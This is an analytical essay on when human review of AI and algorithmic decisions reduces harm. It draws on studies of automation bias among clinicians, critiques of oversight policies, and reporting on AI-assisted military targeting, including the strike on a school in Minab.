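### Unusual cases and biased outputs

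A doctor can correct a recommendation that is right for most patients but wrong for a particular one. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that assesses a treatment's risk on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available if needed. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can adjust the estimate. Similarly, nH Predict's matching could take little account of Frances Walter's allergy to pain medicine.

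For this to work, the reviewer must learn the unusual fact, see why it matters and be free to depart from the recommendation. The reviewer must also use that freedom sparingly, because every case is unusual in some way, and a reviewer who adjusts all of them loses the benefit of treating similar people alike.

That freedom may also shrink over time. Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI in the courts will encourage a shift from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, towards a more standardised "codified justice". If they are right, a judge could keep the formal power to make exceptions while colleagues and the public increasingly saw them as unfair.

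Correcting bias is harder, because a reviewer usually sees one case at a time and bias often shows up only across many. COMPAS is an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, notes that it more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. A judge who knows this still can't tell whether a particular Black defendant's score is too high. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of the criticisms, and whether the scores are fair depends largely on which definition of fairness is used.

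Facial recognition is a more promising case. Such systems have made more mistakes with Black women than with white men, but a reviewer can compare the two photographs directly. The check works if the reviewer is better than the system at recognising the people it tends to misidentify. But reviewers can also add their own bias. Crootof and colleagues cite research in which people followed or rejected algorithmic advice in biased ways, so a reviewer may not make a biased system fairer.

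### Backstops and delays

A human reviewer can also take over when the system fails. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, although the pilots tried to override the automated flight-control software. The software had a design flaw, and Boeing had misled the American aviation regulator about the software, which left pilots with inadequate training materials. To take over successfully, a reviewer must understand what the automation can do, notice when it fails and have controls that work. Reviewers also need practice, which the crew of Air France flight 447 lacked and which is difficult to get on a system that rarely fails.

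Slowing a system down demands much less of the reviewer. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a person to approve each trade in high-frequency trading, where much of the danger comes from speed. Delay also limits how far a mistake can spread. Michigan eventually reversed 44,000 fraud cases. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on each file can approve at most 60 in an eight-hour day, so a faulty rule would have harmed fewer people before anyone noticed.

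This argument works even if the reviewer has no special insight, but a person who clicks "approve" every few seconds adds very little delay. Delay also holds back correct decisions, which is harmful if a patient needs urgent treatment. It seems most valuable before an action that nobody can undo. A user whose AI agent is about to delete a folder may need only a few seconds to remember that there is no backup.

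### Giving reasons and answering for the decision

A person who explains a decision could reduce harm even without the power to change it, because people who know why they lost a benefit or received a long sentence can decide whether to accept the decision or contest it. Crootof and colleagues say that the person explaining needs insight into how the system reached its output, since otherwise the explanation is just a story made up afterwards. naviHealth gave hospital staff very little of this insight when it told them that its method was proprietary.

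A human explanation may make a bad decision more acceptable without making it any better. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. A deployer might therefore add a person just to make its decisions look legitimate. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term *skeuomorphic humanity* for cases where a person seems to be in the loop but a machine has full control. They think this misleads the people affected about what they are dealing with and deprives them of a meaningful chance to contest the decision. They quote European guidance under which human involvement counts only if the reviewer has "the authority and competence to change the decision".

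The person who explains a decision doesn't always need the power to reverse it. A nurse may help a family a great deal by telling them that she can't change a denial and telling them who can. The harm comes from letting the family think they have already made their case to the person who decides.

AI systems can now write reasons for their decisions, as judges do, but *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) argues that even an accurate prediction of a good judge's ruling would not rest on the reasons that a valid ruling needs. For example, a system could correctly predict that a judge would grant bail without having found that the defendant is unlikely to flee. People often invent reasons after they have decided, but a lawyer is at least allowed to question a judge's reasons.

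A reviewer can also reduce harm by being accountable. People may take more care if they expect to answer for a decision, and a family has someone to question. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold reviewers responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without these, the reviewer may just be a moral crumple zone. The incentives also have to be right, because staff will follow estimates more closely if their employer punishes them for departing from an estimate but never for accepting a bad one.

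### Do people owe one another human decisions?

Susienka argues that when a court sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, somebody must "bear the moral weight" of the decision, even if an AI system decided correctly. That person has to endorse the judgement for this particular individual, aware of what it will do to that individual's life. Susienka describes this as a kind of *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents. Doctors and judges owe it especially to their patients and defendants. She argues that AI systems cannot give it, because they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability.

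A decision-maker who only reads out the system's conclusion does not meet Susienka's standard. She also doubts that the power to override the system is enough, because reviewers face pressure to accept what it recommends. A medical director who signs a denial without opening the file has not borne the moral weight of the decision. On this view, the patient suffers much the same wrong as if no physician had been involved, even if the denial was correct.

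One of her supporting arguments is less convincing. She says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but if 90 out of 100 similar patients recover within three weeks, that is evidence about the next one, and doctors use such evidence all the time. A better argument would be that statistics are only part of the evidence and somebody should look at the rest.

Susienka also worries about how people change when they stop making decisions themselves. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on a real defendant may start to ask whether the law is right. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy needs people to take part in forming the values they live by. Greater accuracy would not remove this worry, because a machine could apply an unjust law with perfect accuracy.

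Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, take a different view in the same 2026 volume of the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They hold that nothing, including AI, can diminish the intrinsic dignity of a human being, but that AI can reduce *social dignity*, the standing that people have through their roles. Judges have social dignity partly because they give reasons for their decisions, and they could lose some of it by relying on systems they cannot explain.

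The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Susienka argues that a machine's decision fails to respect people's dignity, and Tamez and Symons accept that we can fail to respect a dignity we cannot take away. They think social standing is the better way to study what technology changes. But protecting judges' standing is a weaker reason for keeping them in the loop than preventing a wrong to defendants. If AI gave defendants fairer trials but lowered judges' standing, most people would probably accept that. Tamez and Symons allow that it may sometimes be good for a role to lose some of its dignity.

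### Deciders who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement. A juror could be the next defendant, which makes a verdict part of how citizens govern themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role reversal makes mercy easier. They consider mercy essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate.

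The role-reversal argument works only if reviewers could themselves be subject to decisions like the ones they make. An official who judges unemployment claims could lose their own job, and a physician at naviHealth may one day need a nursing home. But an insurer's medical director who could easily pay for private care has much less to fear from a denial than Walter did, so having a human decision-maker does not guarantee much role reversal.

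In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if jurors convict more carefully when they imagine themselves in the dock, we could instead require an AI judge to demand stronger evidence. This is a good reply if role reversal is valuable only for its results, but Henderson and Brennan-Marquez deny that. They think role reversal would give us a reason to keep human judges even if machines were better in every utilitarian sense. Their argument is therefore about a wrong done to the person judged, which may not involve any additional suffering.

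### What if the machine is more accurate?

People affected by a decision also have an interest in its being right. *AI on the path to good decisions* argues that in some domains AI may already decide as well as an average person. Tamez and Symons expect AI to help judges treat similar cases alike, reduce the influence of their biases and resolve cases faster. They also expect it to give legal guidance to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

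In the second row of the table, the system alone makes 20 wrong decisions in 1,000, and the system with a reviewer makes 57. It would be hard to persuade the 37 additional people who receive wrong decisions that the reviewer showed them more respect. Susienka accepts that some people may prefer an AI decision, particularly if human officials have a history of treating them unfairly, and would not deny them one. She still thinks something is lost, and wants the public to debate which decisions to reserve for humans.

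Accuracy should probably matter most when a decision has a right answer. Whether a patient still needs nursing care is largely a question of fact, and a more accurate system would spare some patients serious harm. A person could still read the file, explain the result and hear an appeal. The case for putting accuracy first is weaker when a judge decides whether to show mercy, because that decision may have no correct answer.

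*AI on the path to good decisions* also argues that human and AI contributions are now so intertwined that we should hold both to the same standards of accountability. The argument has some merit, since a physician who has seen an estimate of 16.6 days cannot easily set it aside when judging the patient. But that doesn't mean we can no longer tell what the physician contributed. Walter's family could still reasonably ask whether the medical director had read the notes about her pain.

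## When do human checks fail to reduce harm?

Experiments show that human reviewers often make a system's decisions worse, although most arguments for having a reviewer assume that the reviewer will improve the decisions or at least do no damage. They also show that a reviewer who catches few errors can look much the same from outside as one who catches many.

### People and AI systems together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so its results describe an earlier generation of AI. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

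The researchers measured differences in *Hedges' g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone.

To judge whether a human reviewer helps, we need to compare the combination of person and AI with the AI alone. Where the AI was better than people, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI, so adding a person made the results worse. Where people were better, the combination scored 0.46 above the people, and therefore above the AI too. Having the AI explain its output or state its confidence made no significant difference.

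The reanalysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) argues that these results are too gloomy because most participants had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations, people and AI together scored 0.3 above the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below.

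The 0.3 figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because an explanation is more useful to people who have seen how often such explanations come with wrong answers. Many reviewers never learn how often that happens. A physician who wrongly denies a claim may not hear about the mistake, particularly if few patients appeal.

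### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

The best-known medical experiment on errors of commission is by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews alongside more recent work. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

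| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers corrected 19.8 per cent of the wrong suggestions and replaced 20.3 per cent of the right ones with wrong answers, about the same as if they had overridden suggestions at random. By the earlier error formula, even the very experienced readers reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than about 28 per cent of the time.

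That figure depends on people treating a more reliable system the same way, and they might well override it less. The experiment also used no real AI system, 30 per cent of the test suggestions were wrong (far more than in clinical use), and no patient's care depended on the ratings. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not show how large the effect is in routine screening.

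In a smaller experiment on errors of omission, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. This is stronger evidence of damage than the gap in Dratsch's experiment because it compares the readers with themselves working unaided.

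Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. If that is right, some of what we call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice, and a hospital could not avoid that deference by replacing the system with a senior colleague.

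### Doctors and language models

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 physicians to work through written cases and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians apparently made its answers worse. Nobody measured why, but the physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

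Later trials deliberately put errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations that were wrong in three of the six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other half's, after adjustment. The course did not prevent this effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

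People can resist bad advice better when they are told which advice to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which were wrong in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy record and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. However, the ratings came from three other language models, so the checking was not entirely human.

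Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, varied the form of the AI's advice. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed about 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent of those with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. One analysis that allowed for this still favoured the reasoning, while another found no significant benefit. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did the most harm. When the first was wrong, radiologists adopted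 it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases.

Trials with real patients have been more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Some patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and it wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis. Their consultations were 29 per cent shorter. The researchers then tested whether specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments. If they were, a statistical classifier should have been able to distinguish their notes on these patients from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot, but it did hardly better than chance.

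Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. An AI system commented on the decisions of clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care after a three-year diploma. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the system and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment, the results slightly favoured the system, but the difference was not significant, and reviewers found no sign that the system had harmed anyone. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the system. Fewer errors evidently do not always lead to a measurable improvement in patients' health within two weeks.

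Officers in the Kenyan trial presumably erred more often by following too little of the system's advice than by following too much. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious alert, and judged 92 per cent of its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases, and the experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6 per cent.

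Neither of these two trials tested doctors with deliberately wrong advice, which would be hard to justify with real patients. Both measured whether AI made doctors safer by comparing doctors who had it with doctors who did not. No group of patients relied on the AI alone, so the trials can't show whether the doctors made the AI safer. The laboratory and clinical results are compatible, because if a system is rarely wrong, patients can still do well on average even when doctors are bad at catching its mistakes.

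### What a useful check requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: they can decide on an action and carry it out.
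- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly.

The first three amount to a fuller version of the control and knowledge conditions, and Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets all three is morally responsible. On their account, an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

A reviewer who fails only because they did not care is therefore responsible for the failure, while one who lacked any of the other three conditions is not. Real cases are harder to judge because all four conditions come in degrees, and a reviewer may be at fault for losing one of them, for example by coming to work without having slept.

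### When the reviewer cannot tell that the output is wrong

Four common problems leave a reviewer unable to tell whether an AI system's output is sound. The simplest is lack of time. Checking an output usually takes longer than accepting it, so people under time pressure tend to accept what they cannot quickly verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to an AI system more as its output became harder to check. The important factor is how long a reviewer has with the evidence. The Chinese specialists spent only about 15 seconds on each chatbot report, but they then spent about three minutes with the patient. A reviewer who had the same 15 seconds and never saw the patient would be much less able to judge the report.

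A reviewer also needs information that does not come from the system. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, an evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor could dismiss a false alert by examining the patient, but a missed case produced no alert to review. Doctors who saw one patient at a time also could not see how often the model missed cases. Independent information can also lose its value if the reviewer sees the output first. Sterz and colleagues point out that a high risk score makes people notice the facts that fit it.

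Some reviewers have the time and the information but are less skilled than the system. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time at each of two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, so the human check added four errors per 100 cases compared with the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent, so the check removed 17 errors per 100 cases. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

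A reviewer who is usually worse than the system can still help by stepping in only where they have an advantage, if they can recognise those cases. But their skill can fade. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

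Finally, a skilled reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system. Suppose a doctor working alone misdiagnoses 20 per cent of patients and an AI system misdiagnoses 10 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would misdiagnose the same patient in 2 per cent of cases. But some illnesses look like others, and doctors and AI systems learn from much the same textbooks and records. If the doctor is wrong in 60 per cent of the cases the AI gets wrong, both will misdiagnose 6 per cent of patients. The doctor will then miss three times as many of the AI's errors as if their mistakes were unrelated, even when checking honestly and judging each case independently.

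*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how often doctors go along with an AI's mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. In about half, a diagnostic assistant showed them its suggestions, and in the rest it ran unseen in the background. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8 per cent if they could not. So perhaps two-thirds of the agreement with wrong advice would have happened anyway. The cases were deliberately hard, and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant raised the chance that a doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent,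 though the paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations.

### When the reviewer stops looking, or has reason not to

Too many cases can undermine a reviewer's self-control. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who reads 60 files a day will meet an error roughly once every 17 working days. Few people can keep searching carefully for something that rare. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational to focus on other things, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". They also argue that someone lacks self-control in the relevant sense if their job is so dull that a normal person's mind would be bound to wander. That would excuse much inattention, but it would not excuse a driver who streams a television programme at the wheel.

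MASAI, the largest trial that bears on caseload, suggests that checking less can work. It assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which an AI system's score determined whether one or two did. Sánchez reports that screening with AI cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, yet radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The AI also helped radiologists read the scans, so the lighter caseload may not explain the improvement. But the trial shows that a human check can be safe without being equally thorough on every case.

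Pressure to agree with a system affects a reviewer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of people who must file a report whenever they override a system. Someone who knows that an output is wrong but can't easily explain why may accept it. naviHealth's staff targets put stronger pressure to agree on its coordinators.

Pressure can also push reviewers into overriding good advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that judges in several American jurisdictions have often overruled a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. It also cites evidence that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges may detain more people than the tool recommends partly because they will hear about it if someone they release commits a crime, whereas nobody can show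 that a detained defendant would have committed none.

### When the reviewer has no real choice

A reviewer without causal power has only what Sterz and colleagues call *pseudo-options*, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts as real. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Reviewers with formal authority to reject a system's output may still trust it too much. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers were free to reject the computer's matches but judged them correct three times as often as they were.

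*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how narrowing a person's choices affects how responsible they feel. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, it never greyed out the right action. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever participants did, and they then rated how responsible they felt.

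Participants with one available action were faster and more accurate than those with two, four or six. They also felt less responsible for the crash, less able to affect it and less knowledgeable about it. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. The number of available actions did not significantly affect how responsible participants thought the developer was.

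In the nine scored rounds, participants who were offered only one action could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. They could lower the system's accuracy but not raise it, so an automatic system would have done at least as well. The gain in accuracy therefore does not show that people oversee better with fewer choices. These participants had almost no control, so they were right to feel less responsible.

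The results for two actions are more worrying. When the system removed four of six actions, people felt about as responsible as those who had all six, even though the system had made most of the decision. A designer could therefore preserve a reviewer's sense of responsibility by leaving a token choice. Faas and colleagues warn against this, and note that holding the person responsible would be unreasonable if the two remaining actions were poorly chosen. Their participants were not experts and nothing real was at stake, so trained staff might feel differently. The scored rounds also did not test the most dangerous case, in which the AI removes the right action and leaves a wrong one.

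### When a weak check licenses a flawed system

A reviewer who removes more errors than they add can still increase total harm if their presence leads an organisation to use a flawed system more widely. Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and the rest ask for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies ask, so the policies make flawed tools look safe and move responsibility from the leaders who choose the tools to the front-line staff who use them.

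One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about the tool's errors and possible bias, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the scores if they may only support sentences judges would have chosen anyway, and that the court's worries still apply if the scores do change sentences.

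A lower error rate can still produce more harm if the system is used more often. Suppose an agency's system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and officials distrust it, so they use it for only 1,000 cases a year. The agency then adds a reviewer who reduces the error rate to 8.5 per cent. Reassured, officials extend the system to 3,000 cases a year, and the number of errors rises from 100 to 255.

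| Arrangement | Cases | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, limited use | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Reviewer, limited use | 1,000 | 8.5% | 85 |
| Reviewer, wider use | 3,000 | 8.5% | 255 |

Each person is less likely to receive a wrong decision, but the system harms more than twice as many people as before. Any expansion of more than about 18 per cent would outweigh the reviewer's benefit. The same can happen wherever human approval allows an organisation to act more often, including in military targeting.

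Whether the expansion is harmful overall depends on what would have happened to the other 2,000 cases without the system. If staff would have decided them and got 5 per cent wrong, they would have made 100 further errors, for a total of 200, so the expansion makes things worse. If they would have got 15 per cent wrong, the total would have been 400, and the expansion helps despite the weak check. The totals with and without the expansion are equal if staff get 7.75 per cent wrong. Sometimes nobody would have decided the extra cases. An agency that accuses 2,000 more people of fraud because software makes it easy is responsible for all the additional false accusations.

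One objection to Green is that a weak check may still be better than none. If the agency would have used the system for 3,000 cases anyway, the reviewer prevents 45 wrong decisions, and it would be unreasonable to give that up because the check is imperfect. Organisations do sometimes use bad systems without any reviewer, as Michigan did with its fraud accusations. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He does not want governments to drop human oversight and rely on the algorithm.

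So the disagreement is largely about what an organisation would do without a reviewer. Green's argument is strong for courts and government agencies, because his survey shows that many rules allow a tool only if a human is involved, and in *Loomis* the judge's discretion was part of the court's reason for allowing COMPAS. But a survey of policies cannot show how many tools agencies would have abandoned if involving a human had not made them permissible. The argument is weaker for a company that faces no such rule and would use its system anyway. For such a company, even a reviewer who catches one error in five may be worth having if they rarely overturn correct decisions.

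## What does AI-assisted military targeting show about human approval?

The Pentagon says people make every lethal decision. It also uses AI to prepare targets much faster than before, so people may have less time to check each one. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school that the military had apparently listed as a naval facility. Several people should have had a chance to notice the mistake before the launch.

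### From data to a commander's approval

The Pentagon began using Project Maven in 2017, at first to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google helped develop it but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it, as Shabibi recounts in *Maven's dawn* (2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video and radar. According to Military Times, it classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans.

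The military calls the process from identifying a target to hitting it the *kill chain*. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, places Maven between the original intelligence and the later reviews, whose order can vary.

| Stage | Who or what does it | Human decision point? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording what a site is | Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists | No, because there is no AI output yet |
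| Combining data, suggesting and ranking targets | Maven | No |
| Choosing targets and weapons that suit the operation | Targeteers (targeting staff) | Yes |
| Checking that a strike is lawful | Military lawyers | Yes, if they can stop it |
| Confirming targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Human reviewers | Yes |
| Approving the strike | Commander | Yes |
| Firing | Launch crew | Only if the crew has the authority to refuse |

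It is unclear how much these reviewers know independently of Maven. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude model, built into Maven, ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says language models play a smaller role, mainly summarising documents. If Military Times is right, a lawyer may begin with the system's argument for the strike, which makes it harder to judge the target independently.

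Officials told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that in the run-up to the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a careful check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or two and a half eight-hour days for 25 people. A large staff could do that with some notice, and the military had kept many fixed targets on its lists for years. But preparing targets faster does not shorten the time a person needs to find out, for example, whether a building is still a barracks.

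### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports put the death toll at 175 or more, while UN and Iranian officials gave at least 168. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's figure may be the most useful because it includes a breakdown of who died, although it comes from an official of a country at war with the United States.

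Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that it was walled off by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school.

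The explanation of how the school became a target relies mostly on anonymous sources. In March, several news organisations reported a preliminary finding that US Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the site had gone into Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility and then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg had also reported that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

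The Pentagon has not published its findings. Officials say the investigation, which began in March, has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. It had still not explained the strike by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic.

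In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding. The White House dismissed the finding, and as of September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

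### Did AI cause the error, or could it have prevented it?

In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about the strike. The House members asked whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, whereas the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

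The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. The officials did not say that AI had mistaken a school for a base. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

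Nobody has shown that AI caused the error. The claim that staff relied on it too much comes from unnamed officials describing an unreleased report. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, and Maven may never have checked for outdated intelligence. Their claim is compatible with Albergotti's account, since people can create a bad record and then fail to check it because they trust the software.

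Albergotti goes further and argues that AI could have prevented the strike. Image-comparison software might have detected the new walls and separate entrance, and even an internet search could have found the school. But reviewers commonly send a target for this kind of analysis when they notice an anomaly, so the software would have checked the site only if a person already had doubts about it.

Running the comparison on every target would remove this weakness. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes five that are wrong, and the software flags four of those five along with 5 per cent of the correct ones. Reviewers would have about 54 warnings to investigate. At half an hour each, that would take 27 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. Palantir has since given Maven tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the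 tools had already caught some anomalies.

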